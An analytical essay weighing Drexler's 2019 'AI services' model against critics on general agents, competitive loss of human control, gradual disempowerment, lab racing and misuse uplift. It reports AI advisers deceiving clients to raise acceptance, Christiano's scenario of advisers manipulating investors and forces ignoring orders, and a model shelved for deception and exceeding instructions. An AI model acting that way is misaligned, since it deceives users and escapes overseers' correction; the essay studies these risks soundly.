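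Dai's argument was stronger, because a harmful plan is just as harmful whether or not the assembly that carries it out fits the definition of an AGI agent. Shah also argued that existing training methods produced systems that optimize over limited periods, so a good long-term planner might be among the last services developed. That would give people more time, but he conceded that the arguments for Drexler's position on this point were not strong enough to convince everyone.

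Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier doubted that one project could outpace the rest of the world, was more sympathetic to Drexler. In February, Hanson (2019) argued in *How lumpy AI services?* that the dispute was about "lumpiness", meaning how many tasks a single system has to cover before splitting it up becomes wasteful. He compared the critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms. Firms grow by making things for themselves when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, but otherwise they tend to do better by buying from others. Hanson thought the critics were ignoring this history and the experience of programmers who had overestimated how easy it is to build large software systems without internal structure.

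He also quoted the blogger Peter McCluskey, who had looked for a realistic case in which human checking would cause enough delay to create a strong incentive to use an agent. McCluskey did not find one, but he called the example of a cancer cure "close enough to be unsettling". Checking each subtask might delay the cure by hours or by months, and a delay of months would be too long for a patient with weeks to live.

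Hanson turned the dispute into a question of cost, which evidence can help answer. But his comparison with firms allows for an outcome neither side emphasized, in which a company sells thousands of separate services that all run on one model. This may be efficient because training a large model is very expensive and copying it is cheap. The services would do distinct jobs, as Drexler expected, using the kind of general system his critics expected.

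### Pressure to build the more effective machine

In August 2019, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought the report to a wider audience with *Book Review* (Alexander 2019). He wrote that Drexler's ideas now seemed like common sense, and that it worried him that he hadn't thought of them when he read Bostrom's book. He still expected people to build Bostrom's kind of agent eventually. He reasoned that a paperclip maker using the technology of the time would train a system on past attempts to get paperclips, have a person review its plans, and end up making paperclips perhaps 10 percent more effectively. Bostrom's agent, he argued, would do far better, which would give people a reason to build it. Alexander said he did not understand why Drexler disagreed.

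Section 13 of the report contains part of an answer. Drexler complained there that people credit AGI agents with an unexplained breakthrough in machine learning and forget that services could use it too. Alexander makes this mistake when he compares a service built with 2019 methods to an agent built with future ones. If both use the better methods, the agent's main remaining advantage is that it does not have to wait for a person to approve its plans. That advantage may be small for a paperclip factory but very large for a trading firm.

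Alexander also doubted that developers could get enough common sense into a service. People planning a defense against a nuclear attack, for example, have few past cases to learn from, so they rely on a general sense of how the world works. Drexler agreed that such tasks need broad knowledge and the ability to learn during the task, but maintained that a system with both could still be a service. Alexander suspected that the easiest way to train such a system might be to let AIs practice in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo had practiced the board game Go against itself. That would resemble human evolution and might also produce human-like drives.

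The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a more careful account of the incentives in 2021. He was concerned with advanced systems that have two further properties. They plan, meaning they use a model of the world to choose actions that serve some objective, and their model is good enough to predict how gaining or losing power would affect them. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or if people tried to turn it off. AlphaGo has only the first property, because its model covers only a Go board.

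This definition does not require a utility function, self-modification or a long-term goal, and the system can have many parts. Carlsmith noted that many of Drexler's arguments were about self-improving or unbounded agents, which were not Carlsmith's subject. So even if Drexler is right about the AGI agent, the incentive to build Carlsmith's kind of planner would be unaffected.

Carlsmith thought the main incentive to build planners was their usefulness. Selling a product, running a research program and winning a war all involve choosing actions for their results in unfamiliar circumstances. He added that planners might be the cheapest way to automate work even where the work does not need them. Customers may not want flammable tables, but they will get them if wood is the cheapest material. Similarly, developers may find it cheaper to train one general planner and adapt it to many jobs than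 to automate each job separately, especially when they have little data for most of the jobs. He also considered the separate problem of planning that arises without anyone intending it.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, a company automates its chief executive by using one system to generate plans, another to predict each plan's effect on earnings, another to predict whether a panel of people would find the plan legal and ethical, and another to divide it into subtasks. None of these systems alone is trying to raise earnings within the law, but the combination is, so a collection of services can be designed to be an agent. A person could take over the legal and ethical check, which is an advantage Drexler had claimed for services, but Carlsmith expected pressure for efficiency to push that person out as the machines got faster.

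He was less certain than Branwen. He thought people had a poor record of predicting which human abilities AI would need for a task. Writing complex code might seem to require high-level planning, for instance, but it was unclear whether the language model GPT-3 planned at all. He thought planners of this kind might never matter much, and put the chance that they would become possible and affordable before 2070 at about 65 percent.

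*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are already trying to make their systems agentic, because users want it and it makes business sense. Branwen had forecast this.

### Drexler's reassessment in 2023

Drexler returned to the subject in his 2023 review, after the release of GPT-4. In 2019 he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but now a single language model could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. Alexander's review had illustrated the earlier idea by remarking that nobody could ask a service for running presidential campaigns to design a rocket. By 2023, people could ask the same chatbot to do both, though it was not yet very good at either.

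This affected two of Drexler's arguments. He had thought AGI agents would be hard to reach, but he now wrote that general agents might be "more directly accessible than previously thought". He had also argued that a single system with every ability would be very complex. He acknowledged that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)", since they showed how one system can have many abilities without anyone designing each one.

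Drexler also wrote that the development of general agents "seems likely". He had expected this in 2019 too, but he thought advanced services would arrive first and help people manage the agents. If general agents are easier to develop, people may have less time to prepare. Dai had made the same point in 2019, when he asked where the time to prepare was supposed to come from.

Drexler still knew of "no persuasive argument" that powerful, unitary agents were better or safer than equally capable arrangements of task-focused ones, and thought that inertia and bragging rights explained some of the interest in such agents. He also found support for his model in the new technology. Developers were adapting general models to particular roles through further training and instructions, so generality made specialization easier. Language models had also learned a great deal about the world from text,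 with little or no practice at acting in it. At least for the first stage of training, this greatly weakens Alexander's worry that common sense might require something like simulated evolution.

But Drexler found it "far from reassuring" that a language model with no goals of its own can play a character who has them. Depending on the prompt, it may pursue a bounded task or propose a plan for conquering the world. In the 2019 example, somebody had to train a system to maximize money, but with a capable language model, a person could write that goal as an instruction and supply the passwords. The early models were too unreliable to get far with such an instruction, so this was a warning about what better ones could do.

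### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

By 2026, the leading AI systems were general models that people ran as agents, alone or in teams, usually on tasks set by people. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is a good case for comparing the predictions because of its scale and clear result. The equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

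OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presents a proof by an internal AI system that a fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time. At a singularity, the mathematical description breaks down. The company also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026). *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, describes their work as a loop of construction, correction and verification.

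| Feature of the work | Prediction it supports |
|---|---|
| People chose the question, and a proof completes the task | Drexler: very high ability can serve bounded tasks |
| The agents ran on a general model | Shah and Ngo: integrated, general systems replace collections of specialists |
| The work combined construction, correction and verification | Drexler: good results come from combining different roles, including critics |
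| Lean can check the finished proof | Drexler: independent tests let people use systems they cannot see inside |
| Thousands of agents worked at once, at machine speed | Branwen: people leave the inner steps to the machine |

OpenAI's choice of question is good evidence for Drexler. *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that the company "put thousands of agents on the question". The agents needed no goal beyond finding a proof, so OpenAI did not need an agent with open-ended goals to get one of the most famous results in mathematics. In 2019, many readers of Bostrom would have expected an AI that could do this to be a danger to the world already.

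The evidence on structure is more mixed. Drexler recommended different roles and mutual correction, but he wanted the critics to have different knowledge and objectives. Agents that share a model may miss the same errors. Lean is a better example of the independent check he had in mind, because it accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules that don't depend on the prover's judgment. Shah and Ngo were closer to the truth in 2019 than Drexler was about the general model behind the agents.

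A calculation shows why Branwen expected people to drop out of the process. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 agent-hours. A person who spent one minute reviewing each of those hours would need more than 14,600 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. People could not approve each step, but they could still choose the problem and examine the result, which is the kind of oversight Drexler thought compatible with fast research.

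The dispute over credit leaves some doubt about how much of the essential thinking the agents did. Researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had used leaked details of their research, Tech Times UK reported. OpenAI denied having seen their work, according to Live Science. If an important idea came from people, the agents were closer to Karnofsky's tools than one would think from the headlines. Either way, people chose the target and a general model did most of the labor.

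Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case for Drexler. The only output is a text, which a computer can check regardless of who wrote it. No program can check a business strategy or a military plan in this way, and the agents that carry out such plans are useful only if they act in the world. So we cannot infer from the Navier–Stokes work whether people will keep to bounded tasks where open-ended ones offer greater rewards.

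General models can already plan, divide up work and correct mistakes over several days, which weakens Drexler's reasons for thinking that open-ended agents would be hard to build. An owner who wants a money-maximizer can start from the same kind of model. The owner would still need to give it access to accounts and markets, and it might perform badly or refuse, but these are much smaller obstacles than the conceptual breakthroughs that Drexler thought in 2019 would be needed. A company that wants profit also always has a reason to leave its agents running, whereas one that wants a proof can stop them once the checker accepts it.

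## Competitive pressure: whether people keep control of decisions

An owner who leaves an agent running to make money has handed over the work but can still decide what the agent should aim for and when to stop it. Drexler thought competition would take fast, tactical decisions away from people but leave them the strategic ones. He also thought competition would reward manipulative advice and addictive services, though it need not weaken human oversight of basic AI research.

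### Tactical and strategic decisions

Speed can settle the outcome of tactical decisions. Drexler's examples in Section 27 of the 2019 report include launching defensive missiles and high-frequency trading. Anyone who insists on approving every trade will lose money to a rival who lets the software act. Strategic decisions guide what people do over months or years, so people have more time to make them. The stakes are also higher, and people may disagree about what counts as a good result.

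Drexler saw little competitive reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options. A leader who picks one of them gets most of the benefit of the system's judgment and keeps the final say. Drexler wrote that in an emergency the leader could scan a menu of "presumably excellent options" and make "a quick, gut choice".

Drexler used nuclear strategy to show that slow thinking is compatible with fast action. American planners have revised their strategy over decades, yet it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice. Leaders can approve such a plan in advance and leave its execution to faster systems. He expected few events to be surprising enough to require an entirely new strategy devised at superhuman speed, especially if leaders had taken good advice beforehand.

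The delay from a human decision matters more when the rest of the work takes less time. Suppose a chief executive takes two days to choose a plan that takes the company two years to carry out. The choice is about 0.3 percent of the total time, and a rival would gain almost nothing by skipping it. If AI makes the company a hundred times faster at carrying out plans, the two years shrink to about a week, and the same two days become more than a fifth of the total. Branwen expected owners to remove delays of this size. A decision that is strategic today may therefore become tactical once the work around it speeds up.

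Drexler also relied on the self-interest of leaders. He argued that giving AI control of decisions at higher and higher levels brings growing risks and shrinking benefits, so senior people would keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people who no longer trusted them. This exception is large in business, where shareholders can dismiss a chief executive who keeps overruling software that makes better decisions. A chief executive who expects this may stop overruling the software.

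Advisers can also influence a decision by choosing which options to present. If an adviser considers a thousand plans and shows the leader three, the leader never sees the other 997. An adviser that favors one plan can show it beside two obviously worse ones, and the leader will freely choose it. Leaders who rely on shortlists therefore need honest advisers or competing critics, and Drexler doubted that competition would reward honesty.

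### Why a market may select worse advice

Drexler proposed making an adviser honest by training it to maximize *V*, the value of the result if the client accepts the advice, and to ignore *p*, the probability that the client accepts. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a medical adviser can recommend option A, an operation with a hard recovery, or option B, a milder treatment that does less good.

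| | Value if accepted (*V*) | Probability of acceptance (*p*) | Expected value (*p* × *V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Option B | 7 | 0.9 | 6.3 |

Suppose option A is worth 10 to a patient who accepts it and option B is worth 7, but only half of patients accept A, while nine in ten accept B. An adviser optimized for results offers B, because its expected value is 6.3 and A's is 5. An adviser optimized for results given acceptance ignores the chance of refusal and offers A, because 10 is more than 7. If patients pay only for advice they accept, A earns five fees from every ten patients and B earns nine, so a market that rewards acceptance selects B.

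So far nobody has been harmed, and patients do better on average with option B because half of them would refuse the operation. But the adviser optimized for results could beat 6.3 by lying. If it tells patients that recovery from the operation is painless, and 95 percent of them then accept, the expected value rises to 9.5, so training would reward the lie. An adviser trained on *V* alone gains nothing by lying, because the operation is worth 10 to a patient who accepts it, regardless of how many others do.

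Drexler preferred advisers to offer several options, and in this example that also produces better results. Suppose everyone who would accept the operation would also accept the milder treatment. If the adviser describes both honestly, half the patients choose the operation, another 40 percent choose the milder treatment, and the expected value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.8.

This is better than either option alone, and the adviser has not deceived anyone.

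A market that rewards only acceptance can produce much worse advice. For example, option C might be a pleasant tonic that 95 percent of patients accept but that leaves them slightly worse off, with a value of −2. Its expected value is −1.9, so neither an adviser optimized for results nor one optimized for results given acceptance would offer it. But this market would favor it because more patients accept it than accept option A or B. Patients may not notice the mistake, because they seldom learn how they would have done on another treatment. Drexler thought that the most appealing advice would often be harmful, just as the news stories that get the most attention are often false.

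Drexler expected effective countermeasures to manipulation to need AI too, in the form of communication "that influences large audiences". This remedy is awkward because somebody would have to make sure that the systems correcting the manipulation were not manipulating people themselves.

The same pressure acts on services that give no advice. Drexler compared them to foods that stimulate the appetite whether or not they are healthy. He warned that human oversight of a design does not solve this, because a system can give people what they think they want and still harm them. AI companionship is a plausible example. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) noted that AI can supply endless affection and patience, which few people can easily get from each other. They pointed to AI romantic partners and to the growing number of people who called leading AI models close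 friends. They also thought societies take time to learn how to resist a new temptation, as they did with spam and social media.

OpenAI has held back at least one service of this kind. In March 2026 it indefinitely halted work on a sexually explicit chatbot, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting. The company wanted to do long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect users and society. In the terms of the example, it wanted to learn *V* before selling something with a high *p*. That counts against the idea that a company must sell whatever customers will accept. But Newser describes the project as one of several "side quests" OpenAI had dropped, so the company may not have given up much. A competitor could also still sell the same thing.

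### Losing control without a single maximizer

In March 2019, two months after Drexler's report, Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, which offered a rival to Drexler's account of strategic decisions. The essay describes how people could lose control of the future without any one machine seizing it. It starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can learn to persuade a voter by testing thousands of approaches and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn to help the voter decide well in the same way, because nobody can score the decision soon afterwards. Similarly, reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, and investors' wealth on paper is easier to measure than their real control over resources.

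Christiano argued that as AI improves, society gets much better at reaching measurable goals, and these drift away from what people wanted. At first, people notice and correct the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to correct by reasoning about it, so the corrections also come from trial and error, guided by another measure. In his account, many people do get richer for a while, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

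Christiano's story contradicts Section 27 most directly in the case of investors, who still own the companies. Some try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers eventually manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. The investors have all the authority Drexler expected them to keep, but the advisers control which options they see and what they hear about the results.

Drexler's method for training honest advisers also assumes that somebody can measure *V*. This may be easy for a chess move or a bridge design, but the true result of a foreign policy may take decades to appear. If developers use the client's satisfaction instead, the adviser no longer needs to deceive clients into accepting its advice, but it can raise its score by deceiving them afterwards about how well things went. Drexler's separation of *p* from *V* is mathematically correct, but Christiano's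 argument suggests that it protects people least in long-term strategy, where Drexler most wanted them to stay in charge.

Leaders who discover the problem may be unable to regain control of their decisions. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared large-scale delegation to having 100 billion employees who do all the work. People would have nobody else to turn to, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the arrangement. In a similar scene in his 2019 essay, automated forces ignore an order from military leaders. That scene depends on systems that seek influence for themselves, which training might favor by accident, whereas the story about investors requires only effective optimization of bad measures.

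Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, shifted attention from the machines to the competition between their owners. His 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, concerns worlds with many powerful actors. A robust agent-agnostic process, as he used the term, is one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. He compared it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up.

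In Critch's main story, software companies sell an assistant that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that the assistant can direct their staff without them. Companies that do not automate their decisions fall behind, so the software replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with each other, forming what Critch called a "production web", and goods become very cheap. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone understands the danger, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down, and production eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

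Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to keep up. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose importance. The ending is the same each time, so Critch thought that fixing or shutting down one particular AI system would not be enough.

The assistant in this story starts out as the kind of service Drexler recommended, which proposes options for a person to choose from. Drexler expected this arrangement to be stable, but Critch expected competition to turn the advice into control. The two-day choice described above suggests that Critch would be right once companies negotiate and build in hours, because a manager who reads the options overnight would then be the slowest part of the business.

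A company whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders may still destroy the water they drink, because most of the damage falls on other people. This is one answer to the objection that such a company could be just as automated and efficient as the others, and so would have no reason to destroy the water. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can earn $1 million from a process that does $5 million of damage to a water supply, shared equally among them. A company that goes ahead gains $1 million and suffers only $5,000 of the damage it causes, so an AI that serves its owners perfectly will recommend the process. If all 1,000 go ahead, each gains $1 million and suffers $5 million in damage.

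No system in this example disobeys its owner or has an unlimited goal. People have faced problems like this for centuries, and governments often solve them with taxes, permits or bans. Critch's story leads to extinction only if governments fail to solve the problem for a very long time, despite having advanced AI of their own. He did not show that they would fail, but he gave reasons they might, including that cheap goods make it hard to prove harm in court.

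Critch's shorter story about war reads like a reply to Drexler's nuclear example, though he may not have intended it as one. Two countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons, and everyone dies in both versions of the story. In the first, both countries have set their systems to retaliate automatically, and a system malfunctions. In the second, people read the warnings and decide whether to retaliate, but their governments have publicly told them to do so if an attack seems to be under way, and they follow that plan when a false warning arrives. Drexler was right that leaders can choose such a strategy slowly and keep their formal authority. But in a crisis their decisions depend on the information they are shown, and a strategy of threatening annihilation leaves almost no room for error. Critch acknowledged that more reliable detection would reduce the danger, and that slower wars leave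 more time for somebody to make peace.

### What happens when institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* combines these concerns in a broader argument. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these institutions cannot run without human work. About 60 percent of American economic output goes to pay for labor. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reason to educate people and keep them reasonably willing to cooperate.

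AI could remove governments' need for their citizens' taxes and labor, even if every AI system obeyed its instructions. Governments that live on oil revenue can become less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. Many more governments could be in that position if AI companies paid most taxes and machines did most of the policing and fighting. Replacing soldiers and police officers with machines would also remove a safeguard, since people can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

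Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI because AI can make them better as well as faster. They expect AI to become better than people at choosing investments and managing supply chains, and they expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly until they can no longer compete. Drexler had granted that both speed and quality could favor AI control, but thought that in strategy people could get the same quality by choosing among options proposed by AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could judge those options. Politicians may still vote on laws, for example, while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Any board that reviewed the AI's reasoning might need another AI to explain it.

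Drexler's Section 27 is about whether leaders keep control of machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* is also about whether everyone else keeps any control over leaders. The public could lose that control even if Drexler is entirely right about senior decision makers. A president and a few hundred executives might keep every important choice for themselves, with excellent advice, in a country where nobody else's work or consent mattered.

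A remedy for one problem can create another. If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a government that needed little from them and so had less reason to treat them well. Companies made rich by AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder, people remain comfortable but have little influence over an economy that increasingly serves other purposes. In the more severe, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is growing. They argue that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe and could plausibly end in extinction. They explain well why people might lose influence step by step, but give much less reason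 to think that people could not recover it at any step. They also do not estimate how likely or how fast the process would be.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This matters because the protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe lasts as long as institutions need a good deal of human work. If progress stalled halfway, people could still withhold their work and refuse to pay taxes. The rapid advances in AI capabilities in 2026 make a stall look less likely, but institutions may take much longer to rely on those capabilities.

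### Why people might keep more control than this

The history of technology gives some support to Drexler's calmer view. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to produce large gains, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Organizations adopt technology even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like that give hospitals good reason to keep doctors in charge. A system that took instructions too literally would also probably fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with a strategy.

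People can also keep control without approving every action. Skeptics of the catastrophe stories often agree that such approval is a poor safeguard, because the person either approves everything without checking or loses to a less careful competitor. But an owner can limit a system's access, check its records, set alarms for unusual behavior and make its actions reversible. In stock markets, for example, software makes trading decisions far faster than anyone can follow, but people set the conditions under which it must stop. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in prices, and new rules afterward introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

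Competition can reward safety. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader. Cruise moved more aggressively and fell behind after regulators took away its license. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. But many older industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them pay for the harm they caused.

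With social media, by contrast, TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on automated recommendations, and regulators reacted slowly. When a car hits someone, everybody can see the harm and who caused it, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation systems do. Circuit breakers and lawsuits work well for visible failures, but Christiano was describing failures in which every available measure looks good. Seductive services and strategic advice are both more like social media than like cars. War is harder still, because secrecy hides failures and a country may accept a risk that no company could insure.

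It is difficult to tell from how widely people use AI whether they have already begun handing over strategic decisions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its *risks and controls for multi agent systems report*, found that organizations were deploying AI agents rapidly, which fits every account in this section. An agent that orders supplies within a budget is making tactical decisions for the manager who sets the budget, as Drexler expected. If the manager starts accepting whatever budget another agent proposes, the company has moved toward Critch's story, although its organization chart still looks the same.

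Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. In early 2025 they thought that individual people still guided most economic activity, and that automated systems had taken over only a small share of choices, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendations. Apart from product recommendations, these areas are close to Drexler's tactical examples. Evidence against Section 27 would include large companies letting AI choose their markets or mergers, or executives almost never rejecting its recommendations. A low rejection rate would be ambiguous, though, because executives should also seldom reject excellent advice.

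### Oversight and racing among AI companies

AI developers are under as much competitive pressure as anyone, and they make the systems that everyone else uses. In Section 24, Drexler argued that the pressure to develop AI quickly need not stop people from supervising its development. He distinguished participating in research, by carrying out some of the steps, from guiding it, by setting goals and judging results, and from monitoring it for trouble. Suppose an automated laboratory tests 1,000 training methods overnight. Requiring a researcher to approve each test would slow the work enormously, but the researcher could choose the goal in the evening and examine the results in the morning, while a colleague monitored how much computing power the tests used, without causing any delay.

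Monitoring is meant to let people intervene, but stopping a dangerous project causes delay. A company under competitive pressure may willingly pay for monitors and still hesitate to act on what they find. Drexler assumed that basic research has few direct effects on the world, so most of the danger comes later, with applications. General models make this separation less clear, because a model still in the laboratory may already be able to attack computer systems.

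OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Oversight therefore interrupted some work inside the company, contrary to the most optimistic reading of Section 24. But the company intervened before the model was on sale, which is what Drexler hoped monitoring would make possible.

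Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed a pause in some model work only days after its rival Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so both had reason to impress investors. In a simple race, neither would slow down while the other kept going. OpenAI did slow down, but only briefly. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September, followed by GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month.

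On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the company had built the model to do more complex tasks with less human help and had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October.

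The decision is good evidence against a simple race, in which every company releases its best model as soon as it can. It also gives some support to Section 27. The limits that people want to place on a machine's authority can help make it a good product. Customers wanted to delegate longer tasks, and OpenAI was trying to sell them a system that could do them, but it judged a system unfit for sale if it would not come back for instructions.

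How far this restraint would extend depends on who bears the cost of a failure. Let *G* be what a company gains by releasing a model now, *q* the probability of a serious failure, *L* the company's own loss if that happens, and *H* the harm to everyone else. A company that considers only its own interests releases the model if

*G* > *q* × *L*,

whereas the public would want it to count *H* as well:

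*G* > *q* × (*L* + *H*).

A company can cancel a release for sound reasons and still take risks that the public would refuse. As an invented example, suppose that an early release is worth $200 million to the company, and that a failure would cost the company $3 billion and everyone else $20 billion. If the probability of failure is 10 percent, the company's expected loss is $300 million, so it holds the model back. If further work reduces the probability to 5 percent, the expected loss falls to $150 million and the company releases the model, although the expected harm to others is still $1 billion.

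GPT-6.1 Astra was probably an easy case by this test. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would have hurt OpenAI's own customers, so *L* was high. *G* may also have been low. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed", and the cancelled version would have replaced one that was only weeks old. A company whose only competitive model failed its safety tests would have much more to lose by holding it back.

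## Misuse of AI services: a brief warning in 2019 and the evidence since 2023

A model that never deceives its users or exceeds its instructions can still do great harm if a user tells it to. In his brief 2019 entry on bad actors, Drexler expected advanced services to strengthen them "in ways both expected and as-yet unimagined".

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had described the expected misuses at length a year earlier, looking about five years ahead. Its 26 authors came from universities, OpenAI, a digital rights group and a security company, and several worked at the same institute as Drexler. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, to make some new ones possible, and to make the typical attack more precisely targeted and harder to trace. One of their main examples was phishing, in which an attacker sends messages that trick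 people into giving away passwords. Attackers had to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and sending a carefully researched message to a few. Software that did the research would let them send carefully researched messages to thousands.

Most of these threats involve a single tool that makes one kind of attack easier, whereas comprehensive services would help with every part of a project.

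### Why a full set of services helps an attacker more than one tool

An attack may fail because the attacker lacks only one of the skills it requires. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s had no known victims. When it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, it used a nerve agent.

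In Drexler's model, someone who lacks a skill can find a service that provides it or have one developed. This would give an attacker much of the help an expert partner provides. Criminals find such partners hard to recruit and risky to trust.

A sum with invented numbers shows why completeness matters. Suppose an attack has five steps, and success at one step does not affect the chances at any other. The chance that the whole project succeeds is then

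*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

| Help from AI | Chance at each step | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% at all five | 0.24% |
| One tool for one step | 80% at one, 30% at four | 0.65% |
| Services for four steps | 80% at four, 30% at one | 12% |
| Services for every step | 80% at all five | 33% |

With one excellent tool, the attackers still fail more than 99 times in 100. Help with all five steps makes them about 135 times as likely to succeed as they were without AI. Even going from help with four steps to help with all five makes a large difference, because one weak step lowers the whole project's chance of success.

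The calculation leaves out several practical factors. Advice does not supply materials, so if one step is to obtain something that suppliers control, the chance of getting it might be 5 percent with or without AI. The total would then be only about 2 percent, even with the other four steps at 80 percent each. The police may also discover the project. If they have a 10 percent chance of doing so during each step, the 33 percent in the last row falls to 19 percent.

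The assumption that the steps are independent matters even more. Suppose three groups in ten can do every step and the other seven can do none. Then 30 percent of groups succeed at any given step, as in the first row, but 30 percent also complete the project, because the same groups succeed every time. If attackers all depend on one company's service, their failures can also be linked, because the company may be able to stop many of them at once.

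### Biological misuse: large effects on paper, smaller ones in the laboratory

Researchers use "uplift" studies to estimate how much AI helps, comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Because laws and treaties restrict work on actual weapons, participants usually do harmless tasks that require similar skills.

AI helps a great deal with written tasks. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report compares non-experts with AI to non-experts with only the internet on writing laboratory instructions for recreating a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

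The Transformer news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this result as "almost five times more likely", but the result compares odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a probability of 54 percent. The AI group would then be 2.7 times as likely to succeed, which is still a large effect.

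*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours of work. Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so the participants were not using the models' full abilities. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

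The groups in this study were small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the long coding tasks, usually one each. Some participants had tested language models before, which may have made them better at using AI than an ordinary beginner.

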